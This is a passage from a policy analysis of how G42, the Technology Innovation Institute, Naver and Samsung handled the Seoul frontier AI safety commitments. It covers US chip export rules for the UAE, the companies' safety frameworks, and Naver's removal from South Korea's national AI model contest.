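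*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the Federal Register in July 2026, gives the fullest official account of what the UAE had done to deserve American chips. American export law sorts countries into groups that determine which goods they can receive without a licence. The rule took the UAE out of two groups that carry restrictions related to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons, and put it in a group with close American allies.

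Chips got special treatment. The bureau kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, but exempted a list of approved recipients:

- agencies of the UAE government, including its armed forces, but not state-owned corporations;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which sells cloud computing;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

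An exporter can ship to these recipients without a licence only if every final user of the chips is also on the approved list. Other companies may apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The bureau gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that the UAE had worked with the United States against Iran and its allies, had been a "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024, and had played a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The second was that the UAE was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and had invested more than $1 trillion in the United States. The third was that the UAE had set up export controls to keep sensitive goods from reaching the wrong buyers, and an American export control officer worked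 there with the local authorities.

The rule does not mention AI safety commitments, Seoul, safety frameworks or testing models for dangerous abilities. It describes AI as an industry that attracts Emirati money and as a technology that the two countries have agreed to develop together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gives much the same reasons and adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI investments with investments in American data centres.

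Official reasons can be incomplete, so the list of recipients is also worth checking. Six of the eight American companies on it had signed at Seoul, but the other two, Apple and Oracle, received the same access. Anthropic, which got the Midas Project's best grade for keeping the Seoul promises, is not on the list, though it may never have asked to be. The UAE's government agencies, which had no company pledge to sign, can buy the same chips as G42. The list seems to reflect who was building data centres in the UAE and had the administration's trust.

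In its rule on export controls, the bureau also mentioned the war with Iran and the UAE's investments in American metals and aviation. If officials had valued G42's safety pledge, they could easily have mentioned that too, and it would have given them an answer to their critics. G42's safety work may still have counted informally and gone unmentioned because the rule was about export controls.

### What the critics say

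Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), published soon after the rule, argues that the United States gave away control over computing power and got little in return. The UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments or visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. American officials had used conditions on individual licences to limit Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those limits would lapse without the licences. The analysis also warns that model weights would be easier to steal in the Gulf and that the data centres would be within range of Iranian missiles, which had already hit some Amazon data centres.

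The critics also point to a deal made four days before President Trump's inauguration, when a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for half a billion dollars. The Senate Democrats argue that the purchase and later favours to the UAE raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, rejected the suggestion at a congressional hearing in February 2026, arguing that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway, so the UAE had gained nothing it could not have had otherwise. The Next Web notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

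The administration's defenders credit the approvals to shared strategic interests, and its opponents suspect private ones. Neither side in that dispute credits the Seoul commitments. The complaint that Washington asked for too little is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that safety promises were a condition of approval.

The critics somewhat overstate how much of the security protection the July rule removed. American controls still apply to what approved recipients do with the chips. According to Covington, an American law firm, an exporter would still need a licence if it knew that G42 would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company's military-intelligence or weapons work. That protection is narrower than conditions attached to every shipment, because it depends on what the exporter knows.

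### The April 2027 deadline

The authorisation that exempts G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. They can keep their status if they have become American companies by then. Otherwise they must apply again through the ordinary process and could be refused. The eight companies with headquarters in the United States have no such expiry date.

The rule does not define what would make G42 an American company. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials had promised G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on 4 September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and no decision had been made. G42 declined to comment on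 confidential discussions.

Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own parts of G42, but neither American money nor transparency has been enough on its own to secure American chips. By February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its Emirati computing clusters in breach of export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented".

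The Seoul commitments could not have served the same purpose, because they invite G42 to share non-public information with its home government, which is the UAE's. Washington wanted to see inside G42's data centres itself, and the commitments gave it no right to do so. This helps explain why G42 had to keep offering more after 2024, and why it made offers on monitoring and ownership when it did.

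The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again in November 2026. The new rule took effect on 19 November and aims to stop restricted companies from renting computing power they could not buy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, none of which is the UAE. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, lists them as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

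The rule does not seem to change how G42 obtains chips, but it probably restricts what G42 can do with them. There is no known change to the April 2027 date. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes a new worldwide control on data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to such a data centre. The July exemption does not override controls of this type, so this one should also apply to exports to G42.

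This restriction partly addresses the critics' worry about remote Chinese access. If G42 has few Chinese customers, as its account of its own security implies, the restriction should have little effect on its business. The November rule also exempts qualifying American-owned companies from the licence requirement in the five added countries. The exemption again favours companies for having American owners, and it does not depend on how they test their models.

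### Did G42 hope that the pledge would help?

So far the evidence suggests that the pledge had little or no effect on chip approvals. G42 may still have signed because it hoped the pledge would help it win approval.

In May 2024, G42 could reasonably have hoped that signing would help it secure Microsoft's money and American chips. The Biden administration had collected voluntary safety pledges from AI companies the year before, and nobody could have known that the next administration would care much less about them. Some American officials still saw G42 as a Chinese risk, and signing placed it alongside respected companies. Signing also required little compared with what G42 had already done. It had given up working with Huawei and would later discuss giving up majority control of itself, so it is unlikely to have balked at promising to publish a document.

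The timing makes it just possible that the pledge helped G42 get American chips. G42 obtained some licences for Nvidia chips under the Biden administration. Semafor credits these to G42's security measures. Officials deciding on them in 2024 could also have considered its public promises, though no evidence shows that they did.

Other motives also fit these facts. The September 2024 announcement presented G42's new policies as strengthening the UAE's position as a "trusted global AI hub", which is a national ambition as much as a commercial one. In it, Peng Xiao described Abu Dhabi as a centre for AI innovation that puts safety and trust first. G42 also wanted to sell computing and AI services abroad, and the pledge might have reassured foreign customers whatever Washington thought of it. These motives are hard to separate from the desire for chips, because chips would have served all of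 them.

The signature and the framework are weak evidence of G42's motive by themselves, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before considering either, we put the probability that chips were G42's main motive at 0.5. Suppose too that a company mainly seeking chips would sign at Seoul and publish a framework with probability 0.9, and that a company with any other main motive would do so with probability 0.7.

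In a hypothetical group of 200 companies in G42's position, 100 mainly want chips and 100 have other main motives. Suppose 90 of the chip-seekers and 70 of the others sign and publish. If we know only that a company signed and published, the probability that chips were its main motive is 90 out of 160, or about 56%. That is only slightly higher than the 50% we started with.

The 90% matters less than the gap between it and the 70%. Signing and publishing would be strong evidence of a wish for chips only if companies without that wish rarely did both. The record of the other signatories gives a rough idea of how often they do:

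| Assumed chance that a company with another main motive would sign and publish | Resulting chance that chips were G42's main motive |
|---|---|
| 50%, the share of the Korean, French and Canadian signatories that published | 64% |
| 70%, the invented figure | 56% |
| 82%, the share of American signatories that published | 52% |

These shares are imperfect guides because they leave out any company that the hosts invited but that refused to sign, and because they rest on four companies in one case and eleven in the other. The 90% figure for chip-seekers may also be too high, because the Technology Innovation Institute faced the same chip restrictions and published nothing. A smaller figure would lower all three results.

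The rest of G42's history justifies a higher estimate than the table gives, because few companies have rearranged so much of their business to suit American export officials. But that history mostly shows how much G42 wanted chips, and it isn't direct evidence of why the company signed the pledge. G42 could have wanted chips and still have signed because the British and South Korean governments asked it to.

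A licence application in which G42 cited its Seoul signature would be far better evidence. Suppose 30% of companies that signed to get chips would cite the pledge in their applications, but only 2% of companies that signed for other reasons would. Finding such a citation would then raise the estimate from 56% to about 95%. Licence applications are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether G42 cited the pledge.

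## Why did one Abu Dhabi signatory publish a framework and the other not?

G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) are both based in Abu Dhabi and have close ties to its rulers, so they are the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the six companies. The most likely reason that only G42 published a framework is that it had foreign partners and customers to reassure, while TII's most important audience was the government that owns it. Two other explanations are that TII's models were too weak to need a framework and that TII gives its models away, but both are unconvincing because the same things are true of G42.

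How much there is to explain depends on what G42 took on. A document that asked nothing of the company would need little explaining.

### The dangers G42 promised to test for

G42's framework sets thresholds for two forms of misuse. Under the definitions METR quotes, a model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with substantially greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

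The biological threshold is easier to test. Researchers could give beginners access to a model and compare their progress with that of beginners without it. The cyber threshold depends more on G42's judgment, because the company has to decide which attacks are "powerful" and which damage is "critical". G42 also wrote that it needed to develop safeguards for biological design tools, the specialised AI models that scientists use to design molecules, and admitted that there was less research to draw on.

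The framework has no threshold for loss of control, although G42's publicity suggests otherwise. In a February 2025 press release, G42 listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among the risks with clear thresholds. On its summary page, however, G42 describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential future additions. Cabral reported in the Emirati newspaper The National (*Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework*) that the company's risk analysis would consider autonomous operations in specialised fields. G42 therefore seems to have considered this risk without setting a threshold for it.

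### From a test result to a safeguard

G42 starts with tests that take little effort, using public benchmarks and some of its own. If its model scores lower than another developer's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. Suppose experts have established that a rival's model cannot help a beginner make a weapon, and that model scores 60% on a test of virology knowledge. A G42 model that scores 50% on the same test would need no further study.

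If the simpler tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 promises a deeper evaluation. Its testers would fine-tune the model, give it tools and try to overcome its refusals, so that they do not mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. They may also test a model in the languages it was built for, such as Arabic or Hindi.

The presumption saves a good deal of money and is reasonable for a developer that trails the leaders, but a model that scores lower on a benchmark is not necessarily less dangerous. A model built for biology, for instance, might do poorly on general questions and still be unusually good at the step a weapon-maker finds hardest.

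A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 divides into four levels. There are two sets of safeguards, one against theft and one against misuse of G42's released products, including jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new measures | No new measures; G42 may release the model openly |
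| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Thieves, including state-sponsored ones, are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | The model withstands sophisticated jailbreaks | The weights and key technical secrets withstand concerted attempts with state support |
| 4 | The model withstands concerted, state-supported jailbreaks | The weights withstand concerted attempts with state support |

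G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot provide the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause work on making the model more capable if it cannot provide the necessary security. The first rule is weaker than G42's promise at Seoul, since a company can restrict a product and still sell it to some customers.

G42's framework gives little detail about its upper safeguard levels. G42 promises that once a model reaches a threshold, the company will write a more advanced one requiring, for example, level 3 safeguards. This implies that the present thresholds require at most level 2. The security goals for levels 3 and 4 are also almost identical, and G42's summary page describes level 4 only as "maximum security measures". G42 has put off deciding the most expensive part of its promise, though a company whose models are far from dangerous can reasonably leave such details for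 later.

### The people in charge

G42 created a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee its framework. The board's four members were the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the Executive Leadership Committee, which also approves any changes to the framework.

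All four board members held posts at G42. Andrew Jackson, who led the board, was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company that helps make the Jais models. He was therefore responsible for both building and checking G42's best-known language models. This makes outside checks more important, although the arrangement might work well in a small organisation where one person understands the technology.

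G42 promised two such checks, an annual external review of the framework and a public transparency report. It planned to put the framework into practice in three phases, with six months for setting up governance and basic security, six more for expanding safeguards and red-teaming, and continuous improvement after that.

G42 also had help writing its framework from METR and SaferAI after the Seoul summit. The framework's inexpensive first round of tests closely resembles METR's advice to smaller developers. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, also begins with low-cost evaluations and leaves the demanding measures until a model is closer to being dangerous.

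METR's involvement does not amount to approval. METR states in its list of published policies that including a document is not an endorsement of its substance. G42 named the two organisations in its press release, so it evidently saw some value in mentioning them.

### Has G42 applied the framework?

There is good evidence that G42 set up staff roles and procedures to apply its framework, but much less evidence that it has tested a model against the framework's thresholds. It kept its promise to publish a transparency report. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), issued that October, describes a network of staff "ambassadors", a checklist of more than forty questions for buying AI from other companies, and a repository that tracks every model from the design stage. By then, 92% of full-time employees had completed basic training in AI risks and ethics.

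In February G42 had promised the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The report explains how G42 assesses risk but includes no assessment of a named model. It does not disclose whether any G42 model has come near the biological or cyber threshold, which tests were run, or what score would have worried the company. G42 was still adding information about responsible AI to its model cards.

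The report also shows that some of G42's oversight arrangements were not yet operating. The highest oversight body, the RAI Executive Council, had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage". A committee for frontier AI and sensitive uses had taken over the duties that G42 gave to its governance board in February. The report described external audits as still to come. The first annual review was not due until February 2026, so G42 had not broken its promise, and it may have commissioned one since.

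G42 announced the X-Risks Leaderboard along with the framework, as an open platform to measure how far AI models could assist with cyberattacks or with dangerous chemistry and biology. Published scores would have been better evidence than committees. In its October report, G42 describes two other leaderboards, for medical AI and Arabic writing, but does not mention this one.

*Jais 2* (2026), the paper on a later, openly released generation of the Jais models, describes an experiment with a safety prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to put safety and legality first and to protect users' privacy. The developers ran an Arabic safety benchmark on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with and without the prompt. Both models gave fewer unsafe answers with it.

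This work is useful, but it measures something different from the framework's thresholds. A safety prompt affects which requests a model will answer, while the thresholds concern what the model can do once somebody has overcome its refusals. That is why G42 promised to test models with their refusals removed. The difference is especially important for an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can delete the safety prompt and retrain the model to comply.

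Jais 2 was also fairly weak at refusing harmful requests. *Jais 3* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports that both Jais 2 models refused far fewer of them than the new models did on HarmBench, a standard English test. It is unclear whether G42 took part in Jais 3, whose developers released the weights of six models for anyone to use.

Under G42's framework, only a model at security level 1 is suitable for open release. If the company applied its own rules to Jais 2, it must have concluded that the model had minimal dangerous abilities. That conclusion is probably correct, and the presumption about weaker models would have made it easy to reach. An outsider would still want to know which model G42 used for comparison.

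G42 has kept some interest in AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a G42 employee, Sreejith Balakrishnan, among many people from companies, universities and government institutes. One name is a small sign, but it appeared more than a year after the Paris summit, so the deadline could not have been the reason.

### The Technology Innovation Institute

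TII became known in 2023 for giving away large models. Its biggest, Falcon 180B, had 180 billion parameters and was among the largest models anyone could download at the time. When the Seoul commitments came out, Infosecurity Magazine still described Falcon as one of the biggest large language models.

By then TII had turned to smaller models with Falcon 2, and it stuck with them. The largest Falcon 3 model, released in December 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1 model, released in May 2025, had 34 billion.

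The institute was valuable to the summit's hosts. In its announcement, the UK government named only Zhipu of China and TII before giving the full list of sixteen signatories, and it emphasised that companies from China and the UAE had joined in the promise to hold back dangerous models. The hosts got much of the benefit of TII's participation on the day it signed, though neither TII nor Zhipu then met the Paris deadline.

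In its known comments, TII welcomed the commitments and made some general remarks about safe research. It gave no reason there for not publishing a framework, such as that Falcon was too weak to need one or that one was on its way.

### What differed between the two

Comparing two organisations can provide evidence against an explanation that applies equally to both, but it cannot show which of their several differences was decisive.

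| | G42 | TII |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Private, with Microsoft as a shareholder | Abu Dhabi government |
| Main work | Data centres, cloud computing and AI services | Research |
| Known for openly released models | Yes, Jais | Yes, Falcon |
| Models at the frontier | No | No |
| Foreign partner with a right to audit | Microsoft | None known |
| Framework for severe risks | February 2025 | None as of December 2025 |

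**TII's models were not at the frontier.** This is TII's best excuse under the text of the commitments, and it explains why TII had little to test. It does not explain why TII published no framework. METR discusses G42's policy alongside those of companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models, and G42 still published one. G42's framework shows how easily a weaker developer could comply. TII could have written two pages saying that it had little to test, and promising to compare each new Falcon with a model that others had found safe and to do more only if Falcon scored higher.

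**Open release makes safeguards harder to promise.** This explanation has some merit. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot monitor how people use them, filter their requests or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. METR notes that safeguards on deployment work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. TII could not meet most of the middle and upper rows of G42's table of safeguards if it released a model openly.

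G42's framework avoids the difficulty by permitting open release for models with minimal dangerous abilities, and TII could have copied this. Meta also published a framework, despite having released its Llama models openly. Promising to withhold dangerous models from open release would still have been harder for TII than for G42. G42 would keep its data centres and cloud business if a future Jais model became too dangerous to release openly, while TII would have to give up the practice that made it famous if the same happened with Falcon. This might have made TII hesitate, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

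**TII may have lacked the staff or the interest.** It may have had nobody whose job was to write the policy. That is more plausible than a general shortage of staff, because an institute that can train a model with 180 billion parameters can find somebody to write a short policy, and METR offers developers templates and advice. G42 had a chief responsible AI officer and a head of responsible AI, who would have had to explain to their colleagues why the company had missed a public deadline. TII does research on AI safety, but its safety researchers have no particular reason to draft rules for the institute's own releases.

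**TII had less foreign scrutiny to satisfy.** This explanation fits best, because G42 had to answer to Microsoft. G42's press release on the framework named five American partners: Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. G42's transparency report also lists Microsoft's voluntary AI commitments among "international standards and frameworks", although they are one company's own promises.

G42 was also writing for readers outside the United States. The same list includes the EU's AI Act and principles from the OECD, UNESCO and the G7, and the report describes how G42 follows the UAE's own guidelines. All of these would be useful to a company that sells AI services in many countries. TII, by contrast, has no known foreign shareholder and gives away Falcon, its best-known product. People who download Falcon can complain about the missing framework, but they have no contract with TII that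 they could cancel.

Abu Dhabi's government may also have thought one framework was enough. Cabral described G42's document as reinforcing the company's role as the UAE's leading AI firm and as a possible model for others. If the government mainly wanted something to show at the Paris summit, G42 had already supplied it, and a second document from TII would have added little. But G42's framework does not cover TII's Falcon models, so the government's own institute still lacked the policy it had promised.

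### Did TII need American chips too?

If TII had depended on Washington for chips as heavily as G42 did and still published no framework, that would count strongly against the idea that firms published frameworks to get chips. TII did use American hardware, training Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented through Amazon's cloud.

The licence rules that held up G42 applied to chips shipped to the UAE, but by renting, TII could use Amazon's chips in data centres elsewhere. It is less clear where TII has trained its more recent models, although models of 10 or 34 billion parameters generally need far fewer chips than Falcon 180B did.

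The lack of a published framework from TII is therefore weaker evidence against the chip explanation than it first appears. An Emirati developer could use large numbers of American chips without publishing a framework, but one seeking to import them might not have felt as free to do so. A better test would be an Emirati body that applied for its own chips without having published a framework. TII might become one, or it might never need to apply, if it counts as one of the government agencies that the July 2026 rule exempts.

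## What did Naver and Samsung gain from a pledge made in their own capital?

Naver and Samsung were companies from the host country, so their signatures helped their own president. They had less need than G42 to impress Washington, because the chip licence rules generally didn't apply to South Korea. If they gained anything by signing, it was probably standing with their own government or with foreign customers.

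Naver tried to benefit from its pledge, while Samsung mostly did not. Naver published a safety framework within a month of signing and used it to promote sovereign AI for export. But the South Korean government eliminated Naver from a contest to build a national AI model because it had reused other developers' components. The three teams still competing are led by companies that never signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2026, Naver replaced its framework with one that omits the parts that most closely matched its pledge.

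### Lee Hae-jin's case for more models

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, joined the leaders' session on 21 May. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"* reports that he contrasted search engines, which let users choose from a page of results, with chatbots, which give them one answer. He expected this to affect children and teenagers most. He quoted George Orwell's line about controlling the past to control the future, and warned that if a very small number of AI systems became dominant, people would form their view of history from those systems' answers alone.

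His remedy was many more models, each suited to the culture and values of its region. He said Naver would help other countries secure their own sovereign AI.

On this argument, sovereign AI is a safety measure. If the danger is that everyone depends on a few American or Chinese models, as Lee Hae-jin described, then a Korean model makes the world safer, and so would an Arabic or Thai one that Naver helped to build. Lee's company also had a commercial interest in the argument, because it hoped to be paid for reducing that dependence.

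He may still be right, because people who test a model only in English can easily miss a slur or stereotype that any Korean would recognise. Naver had worked on this problem before the summit. In 2023 it presented a large Korean dataset for reducing bias in AI answers on sensitive social issues at a leading language-processing conference. In April 2024 it held a public contest in which participants tried to provoke language models into giving harmful answers.

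However, the argument has little to do with the severe risks that the Seoul thresholds mainly address. A model that answers questions about Korean history very well could still help somebody make a nerve agent. Each additional capable developer is also another company that must be careful.

Lee Hae-jin also told the summit that Naver would publish a safety framework in June. Naver published it on 17 June, 27 days after signing and almost eight months before the deadline. It had probably started writing the framework before the summit, since it already had AI ethics principles from 2021 and a procedure from 2022 for discussing the ethics of new services. The pledge may therefore have affected the framework's timing more than Naver's decision to write one.

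### The framework of June 2024

The English PDF of the framework needs checking before it is used as evidence of what Naver promised in 2024. The cover lists 17 June 2024 as the date of first publication but the AI Safety Center as the document's manager (Naver, 2024). Naver created that centre only in March 2026, so somebody must have edited the cover later.

The main provisions do date from 2024. An English text Naver (2024) posted that August has the same risk types, testing schedule and matrix, and does not mention the new centre. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described the same provisions at the launch. The August text lacks the PDF's closing pages on future work, although those pages resemble plans Naver announced in June.

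Naver divided the dangers of AI into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control in drastic terms, as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". To look for it, staff would first sort AI systems by how advanced they were:

- "Hyperscale" systems had no regular evaluation.
- "Frontier" systems, with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, had an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold.
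- "Future" systems would get a schedule once people knew what they could do.

Naver suggested using training compute as a rough measure of performance. If it evaluated a model in January and in February finished another that had taken six times as much compute, it would evaluate the new model at once instead of waiting until April. The sixfold rule is a precaution against sudden jumps. Under steady growth, the three-month date would nearly always come first, because growing sixfold every quarter means growing about 1,300-fold in a year.

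The schedule is unusually definite, but Naver did not specify what the evaluators should test, which results would be alarming or how it would respond to them. It is also not entirely clear which models the schedule covered. In one sentence from August 2024, Naver (2024) called its main model, HyperCLOVA X, both "a frontier AI model", which would put it on the three-month schedule, and "hyper-scale", the category with no regular evaluation.

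If HyperCLOVA X counted as frontier AI, Naver should have evaluated it about eight times before replacing the framework. No published results of such evaluations have been found.

For misuse, Naver used a matrix that sorted systems by whether they had a general or special purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
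| **General purpose** | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has added safety measures |
| **Special purpose** | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

A chatbot that could explain how to make a biochemical weapon would belong in the top right cell, and Naver would hold it back until the company had restricted that ability. A specialised model for developing biochemical materials might belong in the bottom left, where only qualified people could use it. If that model also needed strong guardrails, Naver would not deploy it.

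The last rule is less strict than it looks in the table. Naver's framework introduces such cases with the words "in theory". In a press release the same day, Naver said it would withhold any system needing extensive safety measures, whatever its purpose, until it had adequately reduced the risks. On that account, "do not deploy" means "do not deploy yet", which is still a real restriction and one the Seoul commitments allow.

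Naver gave the final decision to its board of directors or the board's risk management committee. A unit called the Future AI Center would gather concerns from different teams, and a working group would choose which ones to escalate. The people deciding whether to hold back a profitable product would thus have the authority to enforce their decision.

### The 2026 version and Korea's AI law

Naver (2026) dated its AI Safety Framework 2.0 to 7 July and now calls the earlier version "Beta". *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company presented the new version at a forum in Seoul the next day.

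The new framework is about services. Naver lists three groups to protect (users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and, for each group, considers life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. Staff consider the resulting nine kinds of harm when planning a service, then use a new matrix to decide how much care it needs.

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
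|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI systems, especially language models | Services, including those that use other companies' models |
| Loss of control | One of the two main risks | Not covered |
| Misuse | Biochemical weapons are the main example | Part of a wider list of harms; no mention of weapons |
| Regular evaluation | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
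| Strictest response | Do not deploy | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |

Naver gives three reasons for the change. It is putting AI into its search, shopping and other services. Those services increasingly combine several models, some from outside the company, so testing one model at a time may miss problems. And South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026.

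The new matrix shows the Act's influence. Its strictest row is for a "special domain", which Naver defines as the areas where "High-Impact AI" under the Act is used. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law's opening articles, defines High-Impact AI as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in one of the listed areas, which include health care, nuclear facilities, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren.

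This category may catch very little. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government thought no domestic service was high-impact when the Act took effect. Naver refers to areas rather than individual services, so it could apply the row more broadly than officials apply the law. But the law does not give it a clear boundary. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026), a Korean news report from November, describes a lawyer's complaint that companies still did not know who had which duties.

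The Act also has a clause on the most powerful models, which is closer to the subject of the Seoul commitments. DigitalToday explains that the clause applies only to models that meet several conditions, including training that took at least 10^26 computing operations. Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no model in the world qualified. Officials also promised not to investigate or penalise companies for at least a year. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a breach can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000.

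Naver therefore modelled its strictest category on the part of the law about sensitive uses and included nothing comparable to the part about powerful models. Another Korean report, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026), describes an August 2026 bill that would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. The South Korean legislators who sponsored the bill argued that the existing law lacked separate safety rules for such models.

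### How the two versions compare with the Seoul promises

The 2024 matrix partly provides the thresholds that Naver promised in Seoul. Its two questions roughly match two of the permitted kinds of threshold, which concern the setting in which people will use a model and the safeguards in place. But Naver did not define a "high" need for guardrails, so two careful evaluators could put the same model in different cells. Naver also set no threshold for loss of control. These gaps help explain why SaferAI gave this version only 10%, though the score seems harsh for a document with a usable schedule and a rule against deployment.

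Version 2.0 is weaker on thresholds. Naver again leaves "high" impact undefined, and even the highest category leads to an assessment rather than a refusal. Naver promises to determine whether each service meets its safety standards, and presumably it would not launch one that failed badly, but it no longer commits to that in writing. Neither version contains a promise to stop developing a dangerous model.

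In other respects the new version is an improvement. Naver now has an AI Safety Center, which advises the teams that run its services and reports to the executive for corporate responsibility. A company-wide review covers each service from planning through launch and afterwards, and Naver has already applied it to AI Tab, introduced in June 2026. Naver also promises to report regularly on its safety work and take advice from independent experts. These measures probably protect ordinary Naver users better than a quarterly check for the risk that AI could disempower humanity.

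The companies also agreed at Seoul to announce changes in their approach and give reasons. Naver announced its new framework publicly and explained well enough why it wanted to examine services, but not why it stopped covering loss of control. It says that it refined the misuse risks from the 2024 version, but it does not mention what happened to loss of control, the other half of that version. A company can examine both services and models, so adding services was no reason to drop models.

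Naver may have concluded that its models were too weak for loss of control to be a concern, particularly once it was also using other companies' models. That would be a respectable reason, but Naver has not given it, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's other plans. In June 2026 Naver Cloud (2026), the subsidiary that develops Naver's models, announced that it was joining a coalition led by Nvidia to advance "open frontier models". Naver also describes in the new framework its plans for AI agents that reason and act on their own within limits set by users, and a developer moving from chatbots to agents has more reason to consider loss of control.

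### The contest to build a national model

The South Korean government chooses national champions in AI directly. In June 2025 it launched a contest to develop a sovereign model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Of these companies, only Naver had signed the Seoul commitments.

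On 29 December Naver (2025) presented the first results of its project, along with an expansion strategy "Built from the Ground Up". Within days it was defending the origins of its technology. AJP's *Naver's sovereign AI plan questioned over use of China's open-source technology* reported that one of Naver's models contained a vision encoder from Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder converts images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process.

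The Ministry of Science and ICT eliminated Naver from the national AI foundation model contest on 15 January 2026. According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), the ministry allowed teams to use open-source tools but required them to train their models from scratch. They had to clear the learned values in any borrowed component and retrain it on data they had obtained themselves. Naver broke this rule by using borrowed encoders with their existing values, although the encoders' licences permitted it.

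Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed parts were a minor share of the project. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to compete for a place the ministry reopened.

This was an embarrassing way to lose for a company that had promoted sovereign AI to the world at the Seoul summit. The pledge also seems to have earned Naver no credit in the evaluation. The evaluators gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user opinion. Safety was one of several subjects in a set of government tests worth 10 points, and those tests measured the model itself. Neither newspaper's account of the evaluation mentions credit for a safety framework or an international commitment.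 Such credit could not have saved Naver anyway, because a team had to meet the originality requirement whatever its score.

By August 2026 the ministry had narrowed the field to LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Each was to get six months' use of advanced chips, worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026). The prestige probably mattered more than the chips. An industry official told Nam that people had worried from the start that the public would see eliminated companies as technically weak.

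### Naver's other work for the state

Naver kept some of the government's favour. In September 2026 the same ministry chose a group of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud to build a sovereign AI model for cybersecurity. The group can use up to 256 Nvidia B200 chips for ten months. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that it beat a group led by SK Telecom. The ministry praised the Naver group's strengths, including its broad partnership, technical ability and development strategy.

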